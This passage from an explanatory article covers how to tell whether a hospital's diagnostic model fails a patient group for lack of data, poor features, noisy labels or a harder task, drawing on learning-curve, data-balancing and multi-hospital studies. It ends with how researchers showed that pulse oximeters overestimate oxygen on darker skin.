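Estimating the floor requires extrapolating beyond the data, which magnifies errors in the measured points. If b is 1/2, error plotted against 1/√n is a straight line, and extending the line through the points at 100 and 400 examples to 1/√n = 0 gives a floor of 2 × error(400) − error(100). This is 2 × 20 − 30 = 10% for the steep curve and 2 × 20 − 22 = 18% for the flat one.

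A test on 400 patients from group B measures each of these errors with a standard error of about two points. If the two measurements are independent, the floor has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so its 95% interval extends about nine points to each side, which is too wide to distinguish a floor of 10% from one of 18%. The drop in error between 100 and 400 examples has a standard error of about three points, so the hospital could probably tell a drop of ten points from a drop of two. Testing every model on the same patients would narrow both intervals somewhat.

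In practice nobody knows b either. The three curves below all give an error of 30% at 100 examples and 20% at 400.

| Exponent b | Error at 200 examples | Error at 10,000 examples | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 24.5% | 7.8% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 24.1% | 12.0% | 10% |
| 1 | 23.3% | 16.8% | 16.7% |

At 200 examples the curves differ by little more than one point, which is less than the uncertainty of a test on 1,000 patients, so choosing the curve with the best fit would amount to choosing at random. At 10,000 examples they differ by nine points.

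Chen and colleagues explain that irreducible error is hard to estimate from a learning curve because, at practical sample sizes, the part of the error that shrinks with more data tends to dominate the curve. To illustrate this, they simulated data with known irreducible errors of 0.0003 and 0.007, trained models on 32 to 131,072 examples, and tried to recover those values by extending curves from smaller samples.

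*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) reports that forecasts from small training runs become less certain the further they reach, and it tests the fitted curve on runs left out of the fit. The hospital could do the same by fitting a curve to the errors at 50, 100 and 200 patients and checking whether it predicts the error at 400. A wrong prediction would be informative, but a correct one would test the curve over only one doubling, and 10,000 patients is more than four doublings beyond 400. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) reports that extrapolation from pilot data has had variable accuracy, and that adding similar data from outside sources improved it.

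Some curves do not follow a power law. Yan and colleagues trained common types of model on 72 carefully chosen datasets, repeating each curve 25 times. About 14% of the curves either rose at some point as the training set grew or departed significantly from the usual pattern of diminishing returns. The share was 3% for random forests and 5% for logistic regression, but 28% for a simple neural network and 58% for one kind of support vector machine. Power-law fits to these irregular curves had a typical squared error more than ten times as large as fits to the other curves.

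These irregularities could mislead an evaluator in either direction. Some of the neural networks improved suddenly after a period of little change, so more data might still help even when a curve is flat. Other curves had a temporary peak, which for one type of model came when the number of examples roughly equalled the number of features. An evaluator who stopped at such a peak might conclude that more data from group B was harmful. Rescaling the features rarely helped, though one common form largely fixed the neural networks' curves.

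Learning curves for small groups are especially unreliable. *Slice Tuner* (2020), which plans data collection from the learning curves of parts of a dataset, notes that more examples may not reduce the error if they are noisy or represent only a small part of the group, or if training is unstable. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) points out that this method also assumes new data come from the same distribution as the old. If the hospital bought scans of B patients from a clinic with a different scanner, the curve for its own 400 patients might not apply.

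### What a high floor can mean

Even a perfectly measured floor can't separate four of the causes. In Chen and colleagues' account, the floor, d, is the sum of the noise and any bias that remains with unlimited data. The remaining bias comes from a model that is too simple, while poor features, wrong labels and a harder task all contribute to the noise. Labels that are consistently wrong for one group can even produce a low floor, because the test labels contain the same mistakes.

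A richer model can reveal the first cause. Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest replacing a linear model with a combination of decision trees, or allowing the model to use interactions between features. If group B's floor falls, the old model was too simple for B. Chen and colleagues add that an evaluator can compare the bias of two models without knowing the noise, because the noise is the same for both and cancels out. The cancellation is exact for squared error but only approximate for simple counts of errors, where the factor that multiplies the noise depends on the model.

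The evaluator should compare the models' whole learning curves, because a richer model usually has more variance and can do worse on a small sample. Suppose the richer model's error for group B is 0.10 + 2.4n^(−1/2), while the simpler model's is 0.18 + 0.4n^(−1/2). At 400 examples, the richer model errs on 22% of patients and the simpler one on 20%, so the richer one looks like the wrong choice. At 10,000 examples, the richer model errs on 12.4% and the simpler one on 18.4%. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025), which compared decision-tree models of lower and higher capacity, likewise warns that greater capacity does not guarantee greater accuracy, especially with limited data.

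Another approach is to estimate the irreducible error directly and compare it with the learning curve's floor. If the floor is clearly higher, the model is probably too simple. If the two agree, the cause lies in the features, the labels or the task. One classical method uses a classifier that copies the label of the most similar person in the data. Cover and Hart showed in 1967 that, with unlimited data, this classifier errs at most twice as often as the best possible one, so its error rate sets both an upper and a lower bound on the irreducible error.

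On the income data, Chen and colleagues used a five-neighbour version of this method and obtained bounds of 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. A second method, based on a statistical distance between high and low earners, gave 0.1% to 4% for men and 0.1% to 2.7% for women. The ranges for men do not overlap, so at least one must be wrong. Both methods put men's upper bound above women's, but neither method's estimates are reliable enough to subtract from a fitted floor. Mathematicians have shown that nobody can guarantee how quickly such estimates approach the truth without further assumptions about the data.

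A newer approach estimates a group's irreducible error from soft labels, which are probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. Suppose several clinicians read each scan, and a share η of them call the patient ill. If η is the true probability of illness, the best possible answer is wrong with probability min(η, 1 − η). The average of this probability over group B estimates B's irreducible error, and the evaluator does not need the scans to calculate it.

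*Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that this estimate is too low on average when the number of opinions is limited. For patients with an 80% chance of illness, the true value is 20%. One opinion per patient gives an estimate of zero, because there is no disagreement to count. Three opinions give 16% on average and five give 18.6%. An evaluator who collected five opinions on each patient in A but only three on each patient in B would make B's task look easier than it is.

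The estimate can also be too high. Ushio and colleagues discuss a collection of 10,000 small photographs, each with about 50 human opinions. The estimated minimum error was higher than an existing model's error rate, which is impossible for a true minimum. The people giving opinions saw only the shrunken pictures, whereas the original labels in effect described the full-size versions. Clinicians' opinions could also make the estimate too high if a model detects signs of disease in scans that clinicians miss. If the clinicians instead share a blind spot for group B, they will agree with one another and the estimate will be too low.

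Ushio and colleagues show that estimating irreducible error with probabilities from a trained model instead of clinicians can fail even if the probabilities are perfectly calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. For example, if 10% of patients are ill, a model that gives every patient a 10% chance of illness is perfectly calibrated. The formula then gives an irreducible error of 10%, even if a better model could diagnose everyone correctly. Ushio and colleagues prove that a standard recalibration method solves the problem with enough data, but only if the original probabilities rank the patients in the right order.

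This weakness affects a recent extension of the method. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, estimate the lowest error any model could reach while keeping the gap between groups within a chosen limit, using only the soft labels and each person's group. For the income data, they took the soft labels from a logistic regression. If that model is too simple for one group, its probabilities will be too close to 50%, and the estimate will count the resulting extra error as irreducible.

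None of these estimates can separate poor features from wrong labels or a harder task. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* shows that poor features alone can lower the limit on accuracy. Using the income data and records of criminal defendants, the researchers calculated the highest accuracy any model could reach when they capped the gap. They then erased each feature with a probability of 10% for one group and 10%, 50% or 70% for the other, and filled the blanks with the most common value. The highest achievable accuracy fell as they erased more.

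Measuring a new variable can show that the existing features are poor. Chen and colleagues propose looking first for the kinds of people among whom the gap is largest. In the income data, the model missed 41% of high-earning women in executive and managerial jobs, compared with 16% of high-earning men in those jobs. In all other occupations, the figures were 54% for women and 46% for men. They suggest that the recorded variables may explain managers' salaries better for men than for women, and that dividing managerial jobs into finer categories could reduce the gap.

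An evaluator can test such a guess by recording the new variable for a modest sample and refitting the curves before paying to collect it for everyone. If the floor for women falls, the old features were part of the problem. If it stays the same, the new variable may have been the wrong one, the task may be harder, or the labels may be wrong. Adding points to the learning curve can't distinguish these explanations, because the training and test labels come from the same records.

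## When does adding examples of the failing group help?

A learning curve for group B shows how much the error falls as the training set grows, but not which of the new examples caused the fall. If the hospital adds 1,200 patients from B, it enlarges both B's sample and the whole training set. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, separate these two effects. They call the share of the training set that comes from a group its allocation, and they model a group's error as

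error = σ²·n_g^(−p) + τ²·n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group, n is the number from all groups, and δ is the error floor. The law in the previous section had no middle term, so it left out any benefit one group gets from another group's examples.

Either of the first two terms can be zero. If the hospital trains a separate model for each group, each model learns only from its own group's patients, so τ is zero. If group membership has no bearing on the diagnosis, patients from A are as useful as patients from B for learning to diagnose B, so σ is zero. In many cases, neither term is zero. Suppose a density reading rises with illness in the same way in both groups, but healthy members of B have a lower baseline. The model can learn the common pattern from everyone, but it needs patients from B to learn B's baseline.

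Suppose B's error is 0.10 + n_g^(−1/2) + 5n^(−1/2), where n_g is the number of patients from B and n is the total number of patients. With 400 patients from B and 10,000 from A, the error is about 20%. Adding 1,200 patients from B would lower it to 17.1%, while adding 1,200 from A would lower it to only 19.6%. If the error were instead 0.10 + 10.2n^(−1/2), it would also be 20% today, but adding 1,200 patients from either group would lower it to 19.5%. To find out whether examples from B help more than examples from A, the hospital needs a second run that adds the same number of patients from A.

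Rolf and colleagues kept the total size of the training set fixed and varied one group's share from 0% to 100%. They tested photographs grouped into animals and vehicles, skin lesions grouped by patients' age, book reviews by genre, online-course records by education, and census incomes by sex. The average error over the whole population barely changed across the middle range of shares, but the error within each group often changed a lot. For the photographs, the average error rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training set.

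The fitted power laws differed between tasks. For the photographs, a group's accuracy depended almost entirely on the number of examples from that group. For the skin lesions, adding images of younger patients barely improved accuracy for patients aged 55 or over, but adding images of older patients improved accuracy for younger ones. For course records and incomes, the total number of examples mattered more than the group's own number. The individual parameters were unstable, as they often are in power-law fits.

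The law also implies that a training set with the same proportions as the population is not the best, even for average error. If the groups have equal σ and p is 1/2, the best share for each group is proportional to its population share raised to the power 2/3. If B makes up 3.8% of the hospital's patients, as it does of the training set, the best allocation would make B about 10.5% of the training set, or roughly 1,090 of the 10,400 patients.

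Rolf and colleagues tested whether a small pilot could guide a larger collection effort. They drew 2,500 reviews from each of two genres, fitted the law, and chose the split that should minimise the higher of the two genres' errors. On average, this split did better than an equal or proportional one. But when they repeated this with ten different pilots, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 4% for a new set of 5,000 reviews, and from almost zero to 82% for a set of 40,000.

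Petersen and colleagues point out that random label errors make a model need more data to reach the same accuracy. Adding B patients can therefore reduce B's error even when the underlying problem is careless labelling, so the improvement doesn't prove that the hospital had too few B patients. Relabelling the first 400 might have been cheaper. In Petersen and colleagues' own study of Alzheimer's disease, a larger share of women in a training set of fixed size slightly improved the results for both women and men. They suggest that when two groups follow the same pattern but one has noisier data, examples from the less noisy group may be more informative for both.

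### Reweighting and balancing without new data

Before paying for data on new patients, the hospital can give its existing B patients more weight in training. With a weight of 25 each, the 400 patients from B count as much as the 10,000 from A. This adds no information about B, so if B's error falls, the original model had been fitting A better by fitting B worse. This happens, for example, when a model has a single cut-off but the two groups need different ones. Petersen and colleagues likewise treat a gain from balancing as a possible sign that the model is too simple. If B's error does not fall, 400 patients may still be too few.

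Rolf and colleagues found that reweighting helped most when one group made up a very small share of the training set, and less as that share grew. It had little effect on the course and income data, where they used random forests, and it increased the error on the book reviews. Heavy weights also make the fit depend strongly on a few individuals. One unusual patient with a weight of 25 can shift the model as much as 25 patients with a weight of 1.

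With a large neural network, a null result from reweighting is weak evidence. The network can fit every training example whatever its weight, so the weights may hardly change the result. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) compared reweighting with subsampling, which discards examples from the larger group until the groups are equal in size. As the networks grew, the error of the worst-off group rose with reweighting and fell with subsampling. On celebrity photographs, a large network trained on the subsample had an error of 15.1% on the worst-off group, against 25.6% for a small network trained with reweighting. The average error was about 11% for both.

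*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) helps explain why reweighting nonetheless works in some studies. On the same photographs, the best reweighted model stopped training after three passes, when it had trained on only 44% of the majority examples, so reweighting had in effect become subsampling. The researchers recommend trying subsampling first, because it is faster and depends less on training choices such as when to stop. For the hospital, subsampling would mean discarding 9,600 patients from A. If B's error fell despite that loss, the A patients had been pulling the model away from what suits B.

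Training on equal numbers of patients from groups A and B does not remove a misleading link between group and disease. If illness is more common in B than in A in the training data, a model can use signs of group membership as signs of illness. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, study joint balancing, which reweights the data until label and group are unrelated. Suppose 10% of all patients are ill and 4% belong to B. If illness and group were unrelated, ill B patients would make up 0.4% of the data. If they actually make up 1%, each gets a weight of 0.4.

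Schrouff and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits with coloured noise at the top. The colour usually matched the correct answer in training but not in the test. Balancing raised accuracy for the worst-off combination of colour and answer from 38% to 84%. When they added a cross whose position was also linked to the answer, and balanced only for the colour, accuracy for the worst-off group was 56%. When the colour depended on both the answer and the group, that accuracy was zero. Balancing can therefore fail even when misleading cues are present, because the evaluator may have balanced for the wrong one or the cue may be inseparable from the real signs of the answer.

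Balancing can also have opposite effects on similar tasks. In *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction*, training on equal numbers of men and women reduced accuracy on heart failure data from 84% to 76%, with a larger drop for men. On coronary artery disease data, balancing cut the false negative rate for women from 25% to 5%, although the 25% rate varied by about 11 points between runs.

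### Groups whose share makes no difference

Before collecting more examples of a failing group, an evaluator would want to know whether the group's share of the training data affects its accuracy. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* reports experiments on chest X-rays, skin lesions, online comments and coloured digits. For each attribute, such as sex, age or the type of X-ray view, the researchers built 11 training sets of equal size, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They fine-tuned a partly trained model on each set and fitted a straight line to the group's accuracy against its share. A slope of 0.10 means that accuracy rises by ten percentage points as the share goes from 0% to 100%.

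The slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. The X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not its fine-tuning set included any. The skin lesion model was almost ten points less accurate on images from one source when its fine-tuning set included none from that source. The slopes also depended on how much of the model the researchers retrained, and none exceeded about 0.02 when they retrained only the last layer.

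To show how large a slope could arise by chance, they also divided the cases into two groups at random. The true slope for random groups is zero, but the slope measured with full retraining was −0.010 for skin lesions and 0.008 for comments. Slopes of this size on those datasets are therefore not evidence of an effect.

The researchers then tested three common explanations for why some groups are more sensitive than others: the group was rare in the original training data, the original model did badly on it, or one answer was much more common than the other (class imbalance). None worked in every dataset. For online comments, the groups on which the original model did worst gained most, with a correlation of 0.93, and class imbalance predicted the gains about equally well. For X-rays, the correlation between poor initial accuracy and the gains was 0.52. For skin lesions, all three correlations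 were close to zero.

Their explanation is based on the model's representation, the list of numbers a neural network computes from each input before its last layer produces an answer. If ill patients from A and B produce similar lists, and so do healthy patients from A and B, patients from either group should be about equally useful. If the lists differ, the model needs examples from B to learn what illness looks like in that group.

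They measured the difference with total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Suppose one of the numbers is high for 70% of ill A patients and 50% of ill B patients, and low for the rest. The groups differ by 0.2 in their share of high values and by 0.2 in their share of low values, and the distance is half the sum, (0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2. The researchers calculated this distance for each number in the list, using 50 bins instead of two, and averaged the results.

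Their theorem applies to two models with the same fixed representation, whose last layers are trained on data that differ only in the groups' shares. If the distance between the groups is at most ε among patients with the same label, a group's accuracy can differ between the two models by at most 2ε plus the difference in overall accuracy. With ε = 0.03 and the same overall accuracy, changing the groups' shares could move B's accuracy by at most six percentage points.

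The theorem sets only an upper limit on how much a group's share matters. The share must matter little when the groups overlap, but it may also matter little when they are far apart. The condition also concerns all the numbers taken together. Two groups can look alike on each number separately but differ in how the numbers combine, so an average over single numbers can understate the distance. Small samples inflate the estimate. Among the skin lesions, even randomly divided groups had distances above 0.25, which puts the limit above 50 points and makes it useless.

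The wider claim rests on the correlation between distance and sensitivity. With full retraining or training from scratch, the correlation ranged from 0.33 to 0.93, depending on the dataset and the distance measure. Distance therefore accounted for anywhere from about a tenth of the variation in sensitivity to most of it, and each dataset supplied only 5 to 11 attributes. For two large models already trained on more than a million images, the correlation ranged from 0.60 to 0.95. As expected from the distances, balancing the X-rays by view or scanner type raised accuracy by two or three points, while balancing by sex or race did little.

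The digit experiment is cleaner because the researchers controlled everything except the distance between groups. Red and green digits, and digits below and above five, had the same initial accuracy, the same share of the data and the same mix of answers. The distance between low and high digits was about twice the distance between red and green ones. Accuracy on low or high digits dropped sharply as their share of the data fell, while accuracy on red or green digits hardly changed as theirs did.

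The researchers also tried to show that distance causes sensitivity by training an X-ray model to keep the groups closer together. The distance fell by about 13% and the average slope went from 0.010 to zero, but overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%. The model may therefore have become less sensitive to its training data for reasons other than the shorter distance.

For the hospital, a small distance between A and B would be a reason not to pay extra for B patients in particular, but it would not show that the hospital has enough data. All these experiments kept the total number of patients fixed and changed each group's share, so they could not detect a general shortage that more patients from either group would relieve. When the distance is large, new B patients with correct labels would help most, but those with wrong labels could also do the most harm. Jones and Glocker found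 that wrong labels for one group are most harmful when a model can tell the groups apart.

Some groups need only a few examples. *An investigation of race bias in deep learning-based segmentation of prostate MRI* varied the share of Black patients used to train models that outline the prostate, then tested the models on 32 matched pairs of Black and white patients. The performance gap between the two groups was statistically significant only when the training set had no Black patients, though a test on 32 pairs could easily miss a modest gap.

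### Data from another hospital

Few hospitals have unused data from thousands of patients in the group their model fails, so hospitals borrow data from elsewhere. Rolf and colleagues found a case in which borrowed data made a model worse. Their skin lesion collection combined several studies, and the largest, SONIC, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images. All of its lesions were benign. Removing SONIC from the training data raised the AUROC on images from the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905. Their scaling law cannot describe this, because it assumes that more data never increases the error.

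Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, used four public collections of chest X-rays and nine labels. They trained one model on a single hospital's images and another on those images plus a second hospital's, then tested both models on patients from the two hospitals. They measured accuracy for the worst-off of four groups, the ill and the healthy patients at each hospital. Including the second hospital's images lowered this accuracy in 43% of the 108 comparisons, and in 51% when they kept the training set at its original size.

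Compton and colleagues attribute the worst-off group's loss of accuracy to a shortcut. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the images in one hospital's collection and 1.3% in another's, and a network can recognise which hospital an image came from. It can therefore improve its average score by classifying more patients from the first hospital as ill. This raises accuracy for ill patients at the first hospital and healthy patients at the second, but lowers it for healthy patients at the first and ill patients at the second. Of the 47 comparisons in which the worst-off group lost accuracy, 37 had this pattern.

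The size of the harm is less certain, because part of the loss may come from a badly placed cut-off for flagging a patient as ill, which the hospital could move without changing the training data. The median accuracy for the worst-off group was only 16% for pneumonia and 36% for enlarged hearts, so the models were probably missing most of the ill patients at some hospital.

Intensive-care records show similar variation. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, the researchers predicted deaths at 12 American hospitals and described each addition as a trade-off between the sample's size and its suitability. Adding data from hospital 443 raised the AUROC at hospital 243 by 0.08 and lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01. To choose between sources, they trained a classifier to tell two hospitals' patients apart, and treated the hospitals as more distant the better it did. For hospital 199, adding the three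 closest hospitals raised the AUROC from 0.842 to 0.855, and adding the three furthest lowered it to 0.826. This distance is a rough guide, with a correlation of −0.30 with the change in performance when a model trained at one hospital was tested at another.

The same strategy had inconsistent effects on the racial group with the lowest accuracy. When data from the three closest hospitals was added, that group's accuracy rose from 58% to 83% at hospital 443 but fell from 75% to 50% at hospital 199. The researchers attribute the fall to small samples.

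Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, built on this work with the same 12 hospitals. They trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital and then added 1,000 from another. As a control, they trained on 2,000 patients from the first hospital. At hospital 458, adding patients from any hospital improved accuracy overall and for Black and white patients, but almost always lowered it for patients recorded as "other". At hospital 420, accuracy improved overall and for white patients, but sometimes fell sharply for Black and "other" patients, even when the extra patients came from the same hospital.

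Tan and colleagues tested three ways of choosing a source of additional data: the highest proportion of the failing group, the largest number of its members, and the closest match to the target hospital. None of these predicted which additions would help their main model, a logistic regression. All three did for a neural network, but only for Black patients.

Tiny test groups could explain much of this. Each test used 400 patients, and Black patients made up 5% of hospital 420's records, or about 18 people per test, so one changed answer moves their accuracy by more than five points. Averaged over the hospitals, the best source raised accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 points, the middle one raised it by 0.6, and the worst lowered it by 4.1. If none of the 12 sources had a real effect and each measured effect had a standard error of 2.5 points, the best would typically appear to raise accuracy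 by about four points and the worst to lower it by about four.

Tan and colleagues did find one quantity that tracked the gains: mean discrepancy, the difference between the share of a group that the model predicts to have the outcome and the share that really does. Additions that reduced it also tended to raise accuracy for the minority groups. Part of this link is arithmetic. For a given group, mean discrepancy is the number of false alarms minus the number of missed cases, divided by the group's size, and the error rate is their sum divided by the same size. If a model makes mostly one kind of mistake, the two are nearly equal in size. The evaluator can calculate the discrepancy only after training on the new data and testing the result, so cannot use it to predict which source to buy. It is still a reason to check the model's cut-off before blaming the data.

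### How to design the test

If the hospital adds another hospital's B patients and nothing improves, B may still have too few examples. The new patients may come from a different scanner, have labels that follow other rules, or create a shortcut that cancels the benefit. If the new patients come from the same hospital and nothing improves, these explanations mostly fall away and a shortage becomes much less likely. To compare the two cases, the hospital needs four training runs:

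1. the existing 10,400 patients;
2. the same patients plus 1,200 more from B at the same hospital;
3. the same patients plus 1,200 more from A at the same hospital;
4. the same patients plus 1,200 from B at another hospital.

The added patients should include the same proportion of ill people as the hospital's own B patients, because a change in that proportion could alter the results. The third run measures how much of any gain comes from dataset size alone. The table is based on the assumption that this gain was small.

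| B patients from the same hospital | B patients from another hospital | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Error falls | Error falls | B had too few examples, and the other hospital can supply them |
| Error falls | No change or a rise | B had too few examples, but the other hospital's data differ |
| No change | Error falls | The other hospital's data are better, perhaps in their labels or images |
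| No change | No change or a rise | Too few examples is unlikely; the model, labels, measurements or task may be at fault |

A small addition could fail to produce a measurable improvement even if B has too few examples. On the steep learning curve in the previous section, doubling B's 400 patients would lower its error by about three points, while quadrupling them would lower it by about five. Quadrupling the sample is therefore a better test.

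The hospital also needs enough B patients to test on, and it should test every model on the same ones. Suppose the old and new models differ in correctness on 10% of B's test patients and the true gain is five points. About 300 test patients would give an 80% chance of detecting that gain. With a separate sample for each model, the hospital would need about 900 patients per sample. If the measured gain on 300 shared patients were one point, the 95% interval would reach up to about 4.6 points, which would just rule out the steep curve. The hospital should also repeat the training several times with different random draws, because results can vary by more than a point between runs.

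If the hospital has no more B patients of its own, it can use the ones it has to test whether the other hospital's data is a good substitute. It trains the model with only 100 of its 400 B patients, then compares the effect of adding back the remaining 300 with that of adding 300 from the other hospital. Suppose the error falls from 30% to 20% with its own patients but stays at 30% with the borrowed ones. The borrowed patients are then a poor substitute, and if adding 1,200 of them fails to lower the error, the hospital still can't tell whether it has too few B patients. If both additions lower the error to 20%, a later null result from the borrowed data is almost as informative as one from the hospital's own.

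When borrowed data raise the error, the evaluator can help to identify the reason by checking for a pattern that Compton and colleagues describe. In this pattern, accuracy rises for ill patients at the hospital where the disease is more common and for healthy patients at the other hospital, and falls for everyone else. If the pattern appears, the hospital can discard patients until the disease is equally common in both sources and train again. Compton and colleagues found that this often helps, but not always. The evaluator should also compare AUROC within the hospital's own B patients with and without the borrowed data, because a misplaced cut-off cannot affect AUROC.

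All four runs need test labels from a reference standard. Otherwise, adding B patients could lower the measured error just because the model learns the clinicians' mistakes.

Scanning more patients on the same machine cannot reveal poor measurement. To test for that, the hospital has to scan the same patients on different machines, for example 100 members of each group on both the old machine and a better one.

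## How did researchers prove that pulse oximeters misread darker skin?

Researchers have run this kind of paired test many times on the pulse oximeter, which clips onto a fingertip. Its reading, SpO2, estimates what percentage of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, has oxygen attached. The reference standard, SaO2, is the same percentage measured directly in blood from an artery by a laboratory machine. The tests show that many oximeters read higher on darker skin, so a patient who is short of oxygen can appear to have enough.

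### How light becomes a percentage

The clip sends red light (660 nanometres) and near-infrared light (940 nanometres) through the finger to a sensor. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs about ten times as much red light as haemoglobin with oxygen, but less infrared. Skin, bone and veins also absorb light, at a nearly steady rate. The arteries swell with every heartbeat, so less light reaches the sensor, and the oximeter uses this dip to measure the oxygen in arterial blood. The dip accounts for only 2% to 5% of the recorded absorption, according to *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* (Al-Halawani, Charlton and colleagues, 2023).

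The oximeter divides the pulsing part of each signal (AC) by its steady part (DC), then divides the red result by the infrared one:

R = (AC660 / DC660) / (AC940 / DC940)

R rises as oxygen falls. In principle, the division removes the effect of skin colour. If melanin, the skin's dark pigment, blocks half of the red light, it halves both AC660 and DC660, so R stays the same.

In practice the effect may not cancel completely, because light scatters inside the finger instead of crossing it in a straight line. The theoretical formula for converting R to saturation includes the ratio of the distances that infrared and red light travel, which manufacturers assume is the same for everyone. Al-Halawani and colleagues explain that melanin affects how far light travels as well as how much is absorbed, so this assumption may be wrong.

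Manufacturers therefore calibrate each design on volunteers. They record R while measuring SaO2 in the volunteers' blood, and store the relationship in the device as a look-up table. An oximeter is a small trained model with one feature (R), one label (SaO2) and the volunteers' measurements as its training set.

A small optical difference can cause an error. Suppose a person's R is 5% lower than the calibration volunteers' at the same blood oxygen. Using the theoretical formula with standard absorption values, the device would read about 0.7 points too high at a true saturation of 97%, 0.9 points at 91% and 1.7 points at 70%. The error grows as oxygen falls, which is when accuracy matters most.

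### From volunteers to hospital records

Laboratory researchers test oximeters by controlled desaturation, in which healthy volunteers wear the devices and breathe air with less and less oxygen while the researchers draw arterial blood at each step. The first reports of problems on darker skin appeared nearly 40 years ago, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. The FDA's draft of new testing recommendations, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), cites a 2005 desaturation study by Bickler, Feiner and Severinghaus among the evidence that some devices differ in accuracy between light and dark skin, especially at low saturations.

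Many of these laboratory studies concentrated on readings below 85%, which would alarm a clinician anyway, and left open whether a reading that looks safe could also be wrong. In late 2020, Sjoding and colleagues addressed that question with nearly 50,000 pairs of SpO2 and SaO2 from the records of patients receiving extra oxygen or in intensive care. They looked for occult hypoxemia, defined as an SaO2 below 88% when the oximeter showed 92% to 96%. Parr, Beech and colleagues (2024), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, give the rates as 11.4% for Black patients and 3.4% for white patients.

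Two larger studies followed. *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* (Wong, Charpignon and colleagues, 2021) used the first blood test from each of 87,971 hospital encounters in five databases. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* (Valbuena, Seelye and colleagues, 2022) used 30,039 pairs of readings from general wards in American veterans' hospitals. Every study found more occult hypoxemia in Black patients, but the difference varied widely.

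| Study | Oximeter readings counted | Black patients with SaO2 below 88% | White patients with SaO2 below 88% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sjoding and colleagues | 92–96% | 11.4% | 3.4% | 3.4 |
| Wong and colleagues | 88% or more | 6.8% | 4.9% | 1.4 |
| Valbuena and colleagues | 92% or more | 19.6% | 15.6% | 1.3 |

Part of the variation comes from differences in definition. Wong and colleagues included readings of 88% to 91%, at which a clinician might well give more oxygen. Valbuena and colleagues started at 92% because clinicians would probably not respond to readings that high.

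In the veterans' records, the differences between the paired measurements had a standard deviation of 6.6 points for white patients and 7.3 for Black patients. That is more than twice the error the FDA accepts from an oximeter, so much of the scatter probably came from other sources. Staff generally typed in the oximeter readings by hand, the two measurements could be up to ten minutes apart, and some of the blood samples may have come from veins. This noise creates apparent cases of occult hypoxemia in both groups and pulls the ratio of their rates towards one. The medians are less sensitive to it. Median SaO2 was almost the same for white and Black patients (94.0% and 94.3%), but median SpO2 was 95% for white patients and 97% for Black patients.

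Parr and colleagues combined 15 studies with 732,505 pairs of readings from 207,464 patients. Occult hypoxemia was 1.67 times as common in Black as in white patients (95% interval 1.47 to 1.90), or 2.31 times when they counted pairs instead of patients. They rated all 15 studies at moderate risk of bias, often because the records did not make clear which devices produced the readings. None of the studies covered outpatients.

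Like precision, rates defined this way depend on how many patients have the condition. Suppose an oximeter misses 30% of hypoxemic patients, whatever their skin tone, and reads correctly for everyone else. If 50 of 1,000 patients are hypoxemic, it misses 15, and 1.6% of its normal readings are wrong. If 200 are hypoxemic, it misses 60, and 7.0% are wrong. A group with more hypoxemic patients will therefore have a higher rate of occult hypoxemia even if the device misses the same share of them in every group. To avoid this, researchers have to group patients by blood result first and then check what the oximeter showed.

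### The EXAKT study

Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, used a study called EXAKT to show that pulse oximeters misread darker skin. England's National Health Service had lent oximeters to people with covid-19 at home and became concerned about their accuracy. The researchers tested five of those fingertip models on 903 patients on ventilators in 24 intensive care units. A member of the clinical team put two models on fingers of the same hand, waited for the readings to settle, wrote them down and immediately drew blood from a tube already in the patient's artery. The researchers collected 5,656 blood samples, which gave 11,018 pairs of oximeter and blood readings.

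The researchers measured skin tone with a spectrophotometer, an instrument that records the colour of reflected light. They took four readings on the back of the hand and combined lightness (L*) and yellowness (b*) into the individual typology angle:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*)

Skin with a lightness of 65 and a yellowness of 15 has an angle of 45°, which counts as light. Skin with the same yellowness and a lightness of 35 has an angle of −45°, which counts as dark. The team deliberately recruited more patients with darker skin than a typical English sample would include. The final group had 150 patients with dark skin, 305 with brown and 111 with light or very light.

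At any given SaO2, all five models read higher on darker skin. On average, they read 0.6 to 1.5 points higher for a typical dark-skinned patient (−44°) than for a typical light-skinned one (46°), depending on the model.

The effect on detecting low oxygen was much larger. The home monitoring scheme told people to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or less. When SaO2 was 92% or lower, the oximeters showed more than 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of cases for dark-skinned patients and 1.2% to 26.9% for light-skinned patients. Depending on the oximeter model, this false negative rate was 5.3 to 35.3 percentage points higher for dark skin, or 2.3 to 7.1 times as high. False alarms were less common on darker skin.

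All five oximeter models also read too high when oxygen was low and too low when it was high, whatever the patient's skin tone. The upward shift on darker skin therefore made readings more accurate at high saturations. Martin and colleagues say that this undermines the simple view that oximeters work worse on darker skin. The pattern also means that an average error over all patients can hide dangerous overestimates in those who are short of oxygen.

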